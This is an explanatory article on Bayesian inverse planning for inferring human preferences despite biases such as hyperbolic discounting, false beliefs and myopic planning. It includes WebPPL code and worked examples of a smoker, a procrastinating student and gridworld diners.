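# Inferring the preferences of biased and time-inconsistent agents with probabilistic programs

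## The problem and the ideas the method needs

Preference inference means working out what people value from their choices. Economists use it to study how people trade work against leisure, and companies use it to decide which films, jobs or posts to show customers. Most methods assume that people choose what they value, apart from random error.

A smoker who wants to quit is a problem for the assumption that people's choices reveal their preferences. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) describes someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets smoking. A model that predicts he will smoke tomorrow will be right nearly every day. But anyone who infers his preferences from that prediction will conclude that he would rather smoke than not, the opposite of what he would say.

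A forecast of the smoker's behaviour is enough for a tobacconist ordering stock, but someone who wants to advise him also needs to know about his regrets. In their slides for the paper, Evans and colleagues add that values are worth inferring because they are an enduring cause of behaviour, whereas patterns of choice depend on circumstances. If the smoker moves to a town where the nearest cigarettes are an hour's drive away, the old forecast is useless, but knowing that he wants to quit still helps predict what he will do.

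The method simulates a decision-maker as a computer program with particular human weaknesses built in. It then computes how probable each combination of values and weaknesses is, given what the real person did. This requires a few definitions, most of them standard.

### Utilities, states and noisy choice

A utility function U assigns each outcome or action a number that measures how much the agent values it. An agent is whoever or whatever makes the choices. The online book *Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs*, by Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller, John Salvatier and Daniel Filan, uses the example of a diner named Tom. If Tom cares only about pizza, his U gives 10 to an evening with pizza and 0 to an evening with steak frites.

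When outcomes are uncertain, the agent multiplies each utility by its probability and adds the results to get the expected utility, or EU. Suppose Tom now cares about quality, and a meal can be bad (utility −10), good (6) or spectacular (8). At the Italian restaurant, these outcomes have probabilities 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, so the expected utility is 3.2. At the French restaurant, the probabilities are 0.05, 0.9 and 0.05, so the expected utility is 5.3. An agent who maximises expected utility always goes to the French restaurant.

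Real diners are less reliable than that. The usual way to allow for this is softmax choice, in which the agent picks each action with probability proportional to the exponential of α times the action's expected utility, where α is a constant.

C(a; s) ∝ exp(α · EU<sub>s</sub>[a])

Here C(a; s) is the probability of action a in state s. At α = 0 the agent chooses at random, and as α grows its choices approach those of a perfect maximiser. Tom picks the French restaurant about 89 per cent of the time with α = 1 and about 55 per cent of the time with α = 0.1. Softmax errors become rarer as more is at stake. The online book by Evans and his co-authors gives the example of a hiker who may take an inefficient route on safe ground but will almost never step off the steep hill.

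Most decisions come in sequences, and two standard models cover them. A Markov decision process (MDP) models step-by-step choice by an agent that knows the state of the world. It has a set of states, the actions available in each, a transition function that gives the next state, and a utility function U. Walking to dinner through your neighbourhood is an MDP, since you know the streets and the restaurants. In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the agent has only beliefs about the state and revises them as it makes observations. Looking for dinner in a foreign city without a phone is a POMDP, because you find out how good a place is by walking up to it and seeing how busy it is.

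The expected utility of a choice in a sequence includes the utility of the present step and all later ones, so an agent has to predict its own later choices to evaluate the present one. Agents can get that prediction wrong, and much of what people call temptation involves this mistake.

"Noise" can mean randomness in the world or randomness in the hiker's choices. If the path is wet, the hiker may slip sideways whatever she intends, and a sensible hiker plans for this by taking the longer, safer route. Softmax noise is randomness in her choices, and two hikers with the same tastes on the same hill can differ in α.

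### One inference by hand

Bayes' rule lets us infer an agent's utilities from its choices by combining a prior and a likelihood into a posterior. Suppose you wonder whether your new neighbours keep a dog. The prior is how probable you think it is before you have any evidence, based for example on the share of households that own one. The likelihood is how probable the evidence would be under each possibility. Barking at seven in the morning is quite likely if there is a dog next door and unlikely if there isn't. The posterior is how probable you think a dog is after hearing the bark. You compute it by multiplying the prior by the likelihood for each possibility and rescaling the results so that they add up to 1.

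Now take someone who has either a donut or a salad for lunch, and two hypotheses about her. On the donut hypothesis a donut is worth 1 more to her than a salad. On the salad hypothesis it is worth 1 less. Let the priors be equal and α = 1. Softmax then gives the probability that she picks a donut:

- on the donut hypothesis, e / (e + 1) = 0.73
- on the salad hypothesis, 1 / (1 + e) = 0.27

After she eats one donut, the posterior for the donut hypothesis is 0.5 × 0.73 / (0.5 × 0.73 + 0.5 × 0.27) = 0.73.

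If you instead watch three lunches and see donut, donut, salad, the likelihood is 0.731 × 0.731 × 0.269 = 0.144 under the donut hypothesis and 0.269 × 0.269 × 0.731 = 0.053 under the salad hypothesis. The posterior for the donut hypothesis is 0.144 / (0.144 + 0.053), which is 0.73 again, because each donut multiplies the odds by e and each salad divides them by e, so the salad exactly cancels one of the donuts. In general, the odds in favour of the donut hypothesis are exp(α × (donuts − salads)), so they depend only on the difference between the two counts.

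The same formula can be applied to the smoker, assuming smoking is worth either 1 more or 1 less to him than abstaining. If he smokes on six days of a week and abstains on one, then with α at 1 the odds that he values smoking more are e<sup>5</sup>, or about 148 to 1. An observer who thinks he is very erratic can lower α to 0.1, which reduces the odds to about 1.6 to 1. But for any positive α, the observer still infers that he prefers what he does more often. Evans and colleagues set out to correct this reading, which explains his mistakes only as noise.

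### Random error and systematic error

In the online book, the smoker is named Fred and has a fuller history. He smokes every day, has tried several times to quit, and still wants to. He knows the health effects and has learned from experience what the cravings are like.

The standard model allows an agent to have any utility function and any initial beliefs, so it can explain a lot of odd behaviour as sensible behaviour by someone with mistaken beliefs. But Fred doesn't seem to have mistaken beliefs. Evans and his co-authors consider and reject the explanation that he becomes convinced for ten minutes that smoking is a good idea, then changes his mind once the cigarette is out. In a POMDP, an agent's beliefs change in response to an observation, and it is hard to see what Fred would have observed. A craving changes what he wants, but it isn't evidence about the world.

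The other standard explanation, that Fred likes smoking more than he admits, doesn't account for his attempts to quit. He also chooses to buy nicotine patches and throw away cigarettes, and someone who simply preferred to smoke would have no reason to do either.

The remaining explanation is noise. Softmax models random error, which may suit some tasks, such as throwing a ball or locating a distant sound. Fred's error, by contrast, is predictable because it goes the same way every day. It is also local. A man who fails daily to quit smoking may be perfectly steady about his job and his bills, but if the same α governs the rest of Fred's life, an observer who lowers α to explain the smoking will expect him to be erratic there too. Softmax errors also become rarer as the stakes rise, and Fred knows the stakes are high, so his daily smoking is the kind of mistake that softmax noise explains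 worst.

These are signs of systematic error, and smoking is only one example. Students repeatedly plan to finish an assignment early, then hand it in just before the deadline. People forget passwords they made no effort to memorise. They make mistakes in long division even in exams that matter to them. Evans and his co-authors sort such failures into two loose groups. Cognitive bounds are limits of time and memory that would cause any realistic agent to fail on a large enough problem; exact planning in a POMDP, for instance, becomes intractable very quickly. Cognitive biases are failures on problems that look trivial for a simple computer but are hard for many people, such as keeping to a resolution. They don't claim that science has established a sharp line between the two, and the method doesn't need one.

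The method treats U, the utilities before the bias distorts the choice, as what Fred really values. This is a decision about how to use the word "values", and the mathematics won't settle it. Someone could hold that the craving is as much Fred's preference as the resolution. Evans's doctoral thesis, *Bayesian computational models for inferring preferences* (2015), spends a chapter on such philosophical questions, including the difference between people's actual and informed preferences, and adopts a technical definition suited to learning from choices. Siding with the resolution seems right for Fred, who has repeatedly tried to act on it, but less obviously right for someone who enjoys donuts and feels vaguely guilty about them.

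### Where the method came from

The idea of inverting a model of rational choice to explain behaviour has at least two sources. In computer science it is called inverse reinforcement learning, after Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's 2000 paper *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Ordinary reinforcement learning finds behaviour that earns a given reward, whereas the inverse problem is to infer the reward from the behaviour. (Economists call a closely related method structural estimation.) In cognitive science, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum's *Action understanding as inverse planning* (2009) proposed Bayesian inverse planning as an account of how people understand one another. An observer assumes that others plan more or less rationally towards their goals, given their beliefs, which the paper calls the principle of rationality. The observer then uses Bayes' rule to infer the mental states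 behind an action. Evans drew on both traditions in his thesis, where he wrote planners with false beliefs and inconsistent preferences as short programs. His 2016 paper with Stuhlmüller and Goodman used such programs to infer values and biases together. The main bias was hyperbolic discounting, which gives much less weight to anything that isn't immediate. The online book, with chapters dated 2016 to 2019, adds short-sighted planners and includes code for the examples.

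### Planners as probabilistic programs

A probabilistic program is an ordinary program that also makes random choices. Each run gives one result, and the results of many runs approximate a probability distribution. Evans and colleagues write their programs in WebPPL, a language that adds random choices to a subset of JavaScript. Its `Infer` operator turns a program into the distribution over its results.

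`sample` draws a value from a distribution. In an example from the textbook *Probabilistic Models of Cognition*, a program that samples two fair coins returns heads followed by tails in about a quarter of its runs.

`factor(x)` changes how much a run of the program counts by adding x to the logarithm of the run's weight. Suppose a program draws n from 0, 1 and 2 with equal probability and then calls `factor(n * n)`. The results 0, 1 and 2 then have weights e<sup>0</sup>, e<sup>1</sup> and e<sup>4</sup>, so the program returns 2 with probability 0.94. A softmax agent can be written the same way, as a program that draws an action at random and then calls `factor` with α times the action's expected utility. Choosing an action is then the same operation as drawing an inference, an idea called planning as inference.

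`observe` brings in data. It takes a distribution and an observed value, and multiplies the weight of the run by the probability of that value under the distribution. In Bayesian terms, it supplies the likelihood.

The distribution inside `observe` can itself be the result of an `Infer`, which makes the tool suitable for reasoning about people. *Probabilistic Models of Cognition* gives an example in its chapter on social cognition. Sally stands at a vending machine where button A gives a bagel nine times in ten and otherwise a cookie, while button B gives either with equal probability. She presses B. This is evidence that she wants a cookie, because if she had wanted a bagel she would probably have pressed A. The inner inference, which simulates Sally's choice, gives a probability of 0.83 that she presses B if she wants a cookie and 0.36 if she wants a bagel. From equal priors, the outer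 inference gives a probability of 0.70 that she wants a cookie. If both buttons gave a cookie nine times in ten, pressing B would be no evidence of what she wants.

An inference that calls another inference in this way is a nested inference. The donut calculation has the same shape, and in WebPPL it takes a dozen or so lines:

```
var alpha = 1

var choose = function(difference) {
  return Infer({ model() {
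    var food = uniformDraw(['donut', 'salad'])
    factor(alpha * (food === 'donut' ? difference : 0))
    return food
  }})
}

Infer({ model() {
  var difference = uniformDraw([1, -1])
  observe(choose(difference), 'donut')
  observe(choose(difference), 'donut')
  observe(choose(difference), 'salad')
  return difference
}})
```

The function `choose` models the person at lunch. It samples a food (`uniformDraw` is shorthand for sampling from a list with equal probabilities) and uses `factor` to favour the one she values more. The second `Infer` models the observer, who samples a hypothesis about her tastes, observes three lunches and then assigns probability 0.73 to the hypothesis that donuts are worth 1 more.

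The program models the person's psychology entirely in `choose`. To represent someone like Fred, the programmer rewrites that function so that the simulated person can plan to abstain and then fail to, and also makes the observer uncertain about how strong this weakness is.

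## Writing a planner that gives in to temptation

In the lunch program, `choose` only had to compare a donut with a salad. To simulate Fred, the program has to predict what he will do at each of several future steps, and it must be possible for those predictions to be wrong. `choose` and one helper function can do this.

### A single choice

Tom's choice between an Italian and a French restaurant requires no planning ahead. The helper function `value` computes the expected utility of a dinner, and `choose` makes a softmax choice based on the expected utilities.

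```
var value = function(restaurant) {
  return expectation(Infer({ model() {
    return utility(dinnerAt(restaurant))
  }}))
}

var choose = function() {
  return Infer({ model() {
    var restaurant = uniformDraw(['italian', 'french'])
    factor(alpha * value(restaurant))
    return restaurant
  }})
}
```

`dinnerAt` draws a bad, good or spectacular meal using that restaurant's probabilities, and `expectation` averages the utilities. When α = 1, `choose` returns the French restaurant with probability 0.89, as in the earlier calculation.

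### Choosing with later choices in mind

In an MDP, where later steps count too, the expected utility of action a in state s is

EU<sub>s</sub>[a] = U(s, a) + E[EU<sub>s′</sub>[a′]]

where s′ is the next state, a′ is the action the agent expects to take there, and E is the average over both. In the program, `value` now has to call `choose` to find out what the agent will do next, and `choose` has to call `value` to decide.

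```
var choose = dp.cache(function(state) {
  return Infer({ model() {
    var action = uniformDraw(actionsIn(state))
    factor(alpha * value(state, action))
    return action
  }})
})

var value = dp.cache(function(state, action) {
  if (isLast(state)) {
    return utility(state, action)
  } else {
    return utility(state, action) + expectation(Infer({ model() {
      var next = transition(state, action)
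      var nextAction = sample(choose(next))
      return value(next, nextAction)
    }}))
  }
})
```

The online book by Evans and his co-authors tries this out on an agent that moves along a line of whole numbers. The agent starts at 0, can step left, step right or stay put, and gets a utility of 1 for each turn it begins at 3. If it has four turns, it must step right on each of the first three to earn any utility. To value the first step right, `value` calls `choose` for an agent at 1 with three turns left, which calls `value` for each of that agent's options, and so on until the last turn, when there are no later choices to predict. With α = 100, the agent steps right practically every time.

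With α = 1, the agent steps right from 0 only 40 per cent of the time, barely more often than if it picked one of the three moves at random. It expects its later choices to be as erratic as its current one. Even after a correct first step, it expects only a 27 per cent chance of reaching 3, so it sees little value in taking that step. The agent's predictions about its future choices therefore affect its current choice, even before any bias is added.

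The wrapper `dp.cache` stores each result so that the program computes it only once. The agent can be back at 0 after two turns in three ways (staying twice, or stepping out and back in either direction), and without the cache the program would plan the rest of the journey again for each one.

### How a preference reverses

Hyperbolic discounting multiplies the utility of an outcome d steps away by 1/(1 + kd). The constant k sets how steeply the agent discounts, and at k = 0 it doesn't discount. Suppose k = 2 and each step is a day. The first day of delay lowers the weight from 1 to 1/3, a loss of two-thirds. The fifth day only lowers it from 1/9 to 1/11, a loss of less than a fifth.

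In their slides, Evans and colleagues use the example of someone who can have $70 in seven days or $80 in eight. With k = 2, these are worth 70/15 = 4.67 and 80/17 = 4.71 to her today, so she prefers to wait for the $80. Tomorrow they will be worth 5.38 and 5.33, so she will prefer the $70. On the seventh day, she can have $70 immediately or wait a day for $80, which is worth only $26.67 to her. Her information about the money and her utility for a dollar stay the same throughout.

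Exponential discounting doesn't cause such reversals. If her valuation halved with each day of delay, the $80 would always be halved one more time than the $70, and she would choose the $70 whenever you asked. Economists call this property stationarity, and hyperbolic discounters lack it. In an example from *Time Preferences*, a set of teaching notes, someone takes 10 now over 11 one period later, but prefers the 11 when both payments are delayed by another period.

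### The delay index

Evans and colleagues put this into the planner by adding a number d to both functions, where d is how far in the future the agent imagines taking an action.

EU<sub>s,d</sub>[a] = U(s, a) / (1 + kd) + E[EU<sub>s′,d+1</sub>[a′]]

Each step further into the imagined future raises d by one and shrinks the utilities the agent finds there. In code, the changes are an extra argument and a division:

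```
var choose = dp.cache(function(state, delay) {
  return Infer({ model() {
    var action = uniformDraw(actionsIn(state))
    factor(alpha * value(state, action, delay))
    return action
  }})
})

var value = dp.cache(function(state, action, delay) {
  var felt = utility(state, action) / (1 + k * delay)
  if (isLast(state)) {
    return felt
  } else {
    return felt + expectation(Infer({ model() {
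      var next = transition(state, action)
      var nextAction = sample(choose(next, delay + 1))
      return value(next, nextAction, delay + 1)
    }}))
  }
})
```

Each time the agent actually acts, the program calls `choose(state, 0)`, because an action taken now has no delay. Even an agent that has been planning for a week makes today's choice with d = 0.

The expression `delay + 1` appears twice near the end of `value`. In the call to `value`, it discounts tomorrow's outcomes as they look from today. In the call to `choose`, it predicts how the agent will weigh its options tomorrow, and here the prediction is wrong. The agent will actually choose with d = 0, but it expects to choose with d = 1, weighing tomorrow's rewards as if they were still a day away.

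An agent with this mistaken picture is a Naive agent. It expects its future self to share its present valuations. To get a Sophisticated agent, which correctly predicts its own choices, you change one argument:

```
      var nextAction = sample(choose(next, 0))
```

The last line of that block still uses `delay + 1`. A Sophisticated agent knows what its future self will choose, but it judges the result by its current preferences, so it may dislike the choice it foresees.

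Suppose the woman who was offered $70 or $80 is Naive. Seven days ahead, she imagines making the choice with d = 7, compares 4.67 with 4.71, and expects to hold out for the $80. If she is Sophisticated, she imagines making it with d = 0, compares 70 with 26.67, and expects to take the $70. If someone offered to lock in the $80 for a fee, the Naive version would see no reason to pay. The Sophisticated version would pay, but only about four cents, because that is how much more the $80 is worth to her from a week away.

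Fred's nicotine patches and discarded cigarettes suggest that he is at least partly Sophisticated and doesn't trust himself to keep a resolution without help.

### Putting off a task

The online book's procrastination problem shows how much the one argument matters. A student can write an essay on any one of nine days, and she gets nothing if she never writes it. Writing it has a utility of −1 on the day she does it, and she receives a reward of 4 the day after. The reward falls by 0.1 for each day she waits. Let k be 2, and let α be 1,000 so that her choices are almost free of noise.

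On the first day, with the cost and the reward each discounted by its own delay, her options look like this:

| Plan | Calculation | Value today |
|---|---|---|
| Work now | −1 + 4/3 | 0.33 |
| Work tomorrow | −1/3 + 3.9/5 | 0.45 |
| Work in two days | −1/5 + 3.8/7 | 0.34 |

Working tomorrow looks best because putting the essay off by a day cuts the felt unpleasantness of the work from 1 to a third, while the reward, which was already a day away, loses much less.

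If the student is Naive, she waits, expecting to work tomorrow. But the next day the effort is again immediate, so waiting looks best for the same reason. The advantage of waiting over working even grows, from 0.11 on the first day to 0.21 on the eighth. So she waits eight times. On the ninth day she can no longer put off the work, so she compares −1 + 3.2/3 = 0.07 with getting nothing and writes the essay.

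A Sophisticated student has the same utilities and k, but she can't assume she will work tomorrow just because she would like to. She has to predict what she will actually do by reasoning backwards from the last chance.

| Chance | Value of working now | If she waits, she will work at chance | Value of waiting | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.07 | never | 0 | work |
| 8 | 0.10 | 9 | 0.31 | wait |
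| 7 | 0.13 | 9 | 0.26 | wait |
| 6 | 0.17 | 9 | 0.21 | wait |
| 5 | 0.20 | 9 | 0.18 | work |
| 4 | 0.23 | 5 | 0.39 | wait |
| 3 | 0.27 | 5 | 0.31 | wait |
| 2 | 0.30 | 5 | 0.26 | work |
| 1 | 0.33 | 2 | 0.45 | wait |

She waits on the first day because she correctly predicts that she will work on the second. On the second day she would like to put the essay off until the third, which would be worth 0.43 if she could rely on herself to write it then. But she knows that she would put it off again on the third and fourth days, and that waiting now means working on the fifth day, which is worth only 0.26. So she writes the essay on the second day, and the rest of the table describes only her predictions.

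With k = 0 there is no conflict. Working now is worth 3 and working tomorrow is worth 2.9, so she works at once. Her undiscounted utility is 3, compared with 2.9 for the Sophisticated student and 2.2 for the Naive one.

The behaviour is sensitive to both k and the deadline. With the other numbers fixed, a Naive student with k = 0.5 or k = 1 also works at once, because the pull of the present is too weak to outweigh the reward lost by waiting. With k = 4 she never writes the essay, because even at the last chance the work feels worse than the reward is worth. A Naive student with k = 2 would write the essay under an earlier deadline, but if she had thirty chances instead of nine, she would spend weeks planning to work and never do it, because the reward would have shrunk too far by her last chance.

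The book subtracts the penalty for waiting from the reward. If the penalty of 0.1 instead fell on the day the student waited, she would feel all of it immediately, and the advantage of waiting on the first day would fall from 0.11 to 0.03. A modeller who wants to simulate real procrastinators has to decide when people feel such penalties, which is a psychological question.

The naive and sophisticated agents are extremes. Someone may know that she will be tempted but underestimate how strongly, which economists call partial naivety. In the program, her imagined future self would choose with d = 0 but with a smaller k than she really has. Suppose the student's k is 2 and she believes that from tomorrow it will be 1. A student with k = 1 works at once, so she predicts that she will work tomorrow, and waits. She makes the same prediction every day until the last, so she procrastinates exactly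 as long as a fully naive student.

Discounting is only one possible reason for delay. In *Procrastination as temporal decision making*, Chebolu and Dayan also use MDPs to model choices about when to start, continue or complete a task. They begin with mechanisms that depend on discounting, but also ask why people deliberately defer a task when they might fail at it. The planner here doesn't represent fear of failure, though a programmer could add it by making the reward uncertain.

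### Two walks to dinner

An essay can only be early or late. In a gridworld, a map of squares on which an agent moves one square at a time, a bias can also affect the route. Evans and colleagues use one with four places to eat: two branches of a donut chain (D1 and D2), a vegetarian café (V) and a noodle shop (N). The online book's version looks like this, with S for the starting square and # for a blocked one:

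```
#   #   #   #   V   #
#   #   #   .   .   .
#   #   D2  .   #   .
#   #   #   .   #   .
#   #   #   .   .   .
#   #   #   .   #   N
.   .   .   S   #   #
D1  #   #   .   #   #
```

D1 is four steps from the start and D2 is five. The café is seven steps away by the direct route, which passes next to D2, or nine by the loop on the right.

Alice walks up the direct route towards the café, turns left at D2 and eats a donut. Without noise, a planner who doesn't discount would never do this, whatever her tastes. If she preferred donuts, she should have gone to D1, which is closer and sells the same ones, and if she preferred the café, she should have kept walking. Beth takes the loop and reaches the café, walking two steps further than she had to. Alice is a Naive agent and Beth is a Sophisticated one with similar preferences.

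Evans and colleagues give each restaurant two utilities. The agent receives an immediate utility on arriving, for how the food tastes, and a delayed utility one step later, for how she feels after eating it. Suppose a donut is worth 10 at once and −10 a step later, while the café is worth 0 at once and 10 a step later. In total, then, the donut is worth nothing and the café 10. With k = 2, and leaving out the small cost of walking, the direct route looks like this to Alice:

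| Where Alice is | Value of a donut at D2 | Value of the café |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.14 | 0.59 |
| One square before D2's door | 0.57 | 0.91 |
| At D2's door | 1.33 | 1.11 |

From a distance, the pleasure of the donut and the regret after it have almost the same weight and nearly cancel. At the door, the pleasure is one step away and has a weight of 1/3, while the regret has a weight of 1/5. For the first time, the donut looks better to Alice than walking on, although at the start she expected to walk past the door.

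Beth knows about the last row of the table before she sets off. At the fork two squares below D2's door, she predicts that going up will end in a donut, which is worth 0.32 to her at that point, while taking the loop to the café is worth 0.59. She takes the loop, so she never gets close enough to D2 to prefer the donut.

Beth's behaviour depends on how much she values the café. If its delayed utility were below about 5.4, she would expect to turn towards D2 at the fork. Since she would eat a donut either way, she would go straight to the nearer branch, D1. Above 12, she would expect to resist at D2's door, so she would take the direct route past it. Evans and colleagues describe both possibilities for a map with no loop. They add that a Sophisticated agent will also choose inconsistently when it can't avoid a tempting state, so foresight helps Beth only because her map has another way round.

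A single utility for each restaurant could also produce Beth's walk, but only if the café were worth between 2.14 and 2.33 times as much as a donut. If it were worth less, she would settle for donuts, and if it were worth more, she would not need the loop. With separate immediate and delayed utilities, any delayed utility for the café from 5.4 to 12 produces the walk. The split lets the model represent what most people mean by temptation, where food is appealing up close without being very valuable overall.

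Beth did better than Alice by total utility, but the online book describes a conflict between an agent's successive selves. The self that sets out does better if it is Sophisticated, because it can steer the later selves. The later selves do better by their own valuations if it is Naive, because it doesn't stop them from having the donut. The model can describe both views, but treating undiscounted utility as what Alice really values means adopting the view of the self that set out.

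### Running the planner forwards

The delay appears in the imagined self's choice, the value of its outcome, and the real choice. It's easy to put the wrong number in one of them, and the program will still run and return probabilities that look reasonable. The simplest check is to simulate the agent before inferring anything from its behaviour. The procrastination problem is good for this because the number of waits is easy to compare with the hand calculation.

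| Delay for the imagined choice | Delay for its outcome | Delay for the real choice | Waits before working |
|---|---|---|---|
| d + 1 | d + 1 | 0 | 8 (Naive) |
| 0 | d + 1 | 0 | 1 (Sophisticated) |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 (mistake) |
| d + 1 | d + 1 | days since the start | 1 (mistake) |

In the third row, the programmer tried to write a Sophisticated agent but reset both delays to 0. The agent then never discounts the future, so k has no effect and the student works at once. This error is worth checking for when a "discounting" agent behaves the same at every k.

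The mistake in the fourth row is harder to catch because nothing in the output shows it. The programmer has used the number of days since the start as the delay for real choices, so on the second day the student still evaluates the essay as she did on the first. She planned to work on the second day, and she does. The program was supposed to simulate a Naive student, but the simulated student behaves exactly like a Sophisticated one.

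The gridworld does expose this error. An agent with it walks up the direct route, reaches D2's door, still values the donut at 0.14 and the café at 0.59, and carries on to the café, a path that neither Alice nor Beth takes. A Naive planner that never gives in to temptation has either a misplaced delay or utilities that make the donut too weak to tempt any agent, so it helps to run both problems with values worked out by hand. The book's code library, *webppl-agents*, includes gridworlds, a function for drawing them, and ready-made agents for MDPs and POMDPs, which make it easy to compare a new planner with an existing one.

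α needs checking too. At the fifth chance in the Sophisticated student's table, working beats waiting by only 0.02. With α = 1,000 that gives odds of e<sup>20</sup> in favour of working, but with α = 10 the odds are about 1.2 to 1. At that level of noise the neat pattern of waits dissolves, and a single simulated run won't show whether the delays are right.

### A simpler discount curve

Economists often use a two-parameter curve instead of the hyperbola. Outcomes in the present have weight 1, and outcomes x periods away have weight βδ<sup>x</sup>, where β is a one-off penalty for not being immediate and δ is the ordinary exponential discount factor. Bushong (2025), in *Behavioral Economics*, lists several names for this, including present bias, quasi-hyperbolic discounting and, confusingly, hyperbolic discounting. All the inconsistency comes from β, so the modeller has to decide when the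 present ends. An MIT OpenCourseWare lecture puts the boundary at a few days or even a few hours.

A programmer can use this curve by replacing one division in `value`, but the results can change a good deal. With β = 1/3 and δ = 1, an outcome a day away has the same weight as before, but further delay doesn't reduce the weight. The Naive student again waits eight times and then works, and the Sophisticated student now does the same. Under the hyperbola, she worked on the second day because she foresaw that she would otherwise drift to a distant day, and the reward looked so small from there. With the flat curve, finishing at the last chance is worth 0.73 to her on every earlier day, while working immediately is never worth more than 0.33, so she prefers to wait even though she foresees the whole delay.

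## Adding false beliefs and short-sighted planning

Alice and Beth know which restaurants are open before they set out. Real diners often don't, and a false belief can lead to an odd route even without temptation. Suppose Carla starts from the same square on the same map and doesn't discount. Noodles are worth 3 to her, the café 2 and a donut 1, and each step reduces her utility by 0.1. The noodle shop is five steps away, and she is 90 per cent sure that it's open, but it is closed tonight.

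### Beliefs in place of states

To simulate Carla, the program has to keep the real world, where the shop is closed, apart from the world as she imagines it. Her side of this is a probability distribution over states, p(s). She is certain about some of the state, such as which square she is on, and uncertain about the rest. When she makes an observation o, she updates her belief by Bayes' rule:

p(s|o) ∝ p(s) p(o|s)

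Here p(o|s) is the probability of seeing o if the state is s. Suppose Carla sees a dark window from the fork. If an open shop looks dark from there one time in five and a closed shop nine times in ten, the weights are 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 for open and 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 for closed, so she is now 67 per cent sure the shop is open. From the square next to the shop she can read the closed sign on the door, and her belief that the shop is open falls to zero.

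If she had started out completely certain, the rule would fail when she saw the "closed" sign. The sign would have probability zero in every state she considered possible, so there would be nothing to rescale. Even a very stubborn agent's prior must therefore leave a small probability that the agent is wrong.

Evans and colleagues put the belief into the same recursion as the discounting. Writing b for the agent's belief after its latest observation, the expected utility of an action becomes

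EU<sub>b,d</sub>[a] = E<sub>s∼b</sub>[ U(s, a) / (1 + kd) + E[EU<sub>b′,d+1</sub>[a′]] ]

The outer average runs over the states the agent thinks possible. For each state, the agent imagines the next state, what it would see there, the belief b′ it would then hold, and the action a′ it would choose. As before, a Naive agent imagines making that choice with delay d + 1 and a Sophisticated agent with delay 0. The delay doesn't affect the belief update, so an impatient agent learns from evidence just as well as a patient one.

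```
var update = function(belief, seen) {
  return Infer({ model() {
    var state = sample(belief)
    observe(look(state), seen)
    return state
  }})
}

var value = dp.cache(function(belief, action, delay) {
  return expectation(Infer({ model() {
    var state = sample(belief)
    var felt = utility(state, action) / (1 + k * delay)
    if (isLast(state)) {
      return felt
    } else {
      var seen = sample(look(transition(state, action)))
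      var nextBelief = update(advance(belief, action), seen)
      var nextAction = sample(choose(nextBelief, delay + 1))
      return felt + value(nextBelief, nextAction, delay + 1)
    }
  }}))
})
```

`look` gives the distribution over what the agent might see in a state, and `advance` applies the transition function to the belief, so Carla knows which square she has reached before she looks around. `choose` is unchanged except that it takes a belief instead of a state.

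Inside `value`, the imagined observations come from the agent's own belief. Lecture notes from MIT do the same in the standard planner, weighting each possible observation by the probability the agent gives it. Carla therefore expects to find the shop open nine times in ten, and the shop's real state affects her only when she can see it. If a programmer mistakenly passes the real state to `value`, the simulated agent will never walk to a closed shop, whatever its prior, so checking that Carla walks to the closed shop is a good test of the code.

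### A walk to a closed shop

Carla can go straight to the café, which takes seven steps and is worth 2 − 0.7 = 1.3, or she can try the noodle shop first. If the shop is open, she gets 3 − 0.5 = 2.5. If it's closed, she finds out after four steps and has five more to the café, which leaves her with 2 − 0.9 = 1.1. With her 90 per cent belief that it's open, trying the shop is worth 0.9 × 2.5 + 0.1 × 1.1 = 2.36, so she heads for the noodle shop.

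At the shop she sees the sign. The café and D2 are now both five steps away, and she prefers the café. She walks nine steps in total, on exactly the squares that Beth used to avoid D2. An observer who sees only the route could explain it in two quite different ways.

This would happen even if Carla's prior were far below 90 per cent. Checking the noodle shop adds only two steps to her walk to the café, so she does it whenever she thinks the chance that the shop is open is greater than one in seven. If she knows it's closed, she takes the direct route.

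Evans and colleagues are mainly interested in how false beliefs interact with other weaknesses. Suppose Beth, with the same utilities and k = 2 as before, believes that D2 is closed. She sees no danger in the direct route, so she takes it. When she reaches D2, she finds it open, and by then a donut is worth 1.33 to her and the café 1.11. She eats the donut, following the same path as Alice despite her foresight.

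Beth can make this mistake without being certain that D2 is shut. At the fork, the loop is worth 0.59 to her. The direct route is worth 0.77 if D2 is shut and 0.32 if it's open, so she takes it whenever she thinks the chance that D2 is open is below about 40 per cent. If she learned one square before the door that D2 was open, she would still go in, because by then turning back to take the loop would be worth 0.53 and the donut 0.57.

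### Counting only the near future

Carla plans perfectly given what she believes, which is unrealistic for problems much bigger than a few streets. If an agent chooses ten times between two slot machines that either pay out or don't, each trial can go four ways, so there are 4<sup>10</sup> possible histories, just over a million. The order of wins and losses doesn't matter, so the agent only has to consider how often each machine has paid out and failed so far. There are 1,001 such records, counting every stage from no trials to ten. With four machines and fifteen trials, there are 490,314. The online book describes two planners that need less computation for problems like this.

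The Reward-myopic agent plans each action as if time ran out after C<sub>g</sub> steps. It then takes one step and plans again, looking the same distance ahead. With C<sub>g</sub> = 5 and a thousand steps to go, its first plan covers steps 1 to 5 and its second covers steps 2 to 6. An optimal agent works out in advance what to do in every state it might reach, but this agent considers only the states near the ones it actually enters. The book leaves the code as an exercise. Since `value` already tracks the delay, one changed condition is enough:

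```
    if (isLast(state) || delay + 1 === bound) {
```

This works when good short-term results lead to good long-term ones. In the book's example, it fails on a mountain that gets more exhausting all the way to the summit. Suppose three hours of climbing have utilities of −1, −2 and −3, and the fourth hour, at the top, has a utility of 10. A climber with C<sub>g</sub> = 4 sees a total of 4 and sets out, but one with C<sub>g</sub> = 3 sees only −6 and stays at home. A programmer can patch this by adding artificial rewards for gaining height, but those rewards have to reflect the long-term value of being higher up, which the short horizon was meant to avoid calculating.

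Reward-myopic agents and Naive discounters both favour the near future, revise their plans at every step and mispredict their own later choices, but they can behave very differently. In the essay example, a Reward-myopic student who does not discount never writes the essay if C<sub>g</sub> = 1, because she sees the effort but not the next day's reward. If C<sub>g</sub> is 2 or more, she sees both and writes it on the first day. No bound makes her wait eight days and then write it, as the Naive discounter does.

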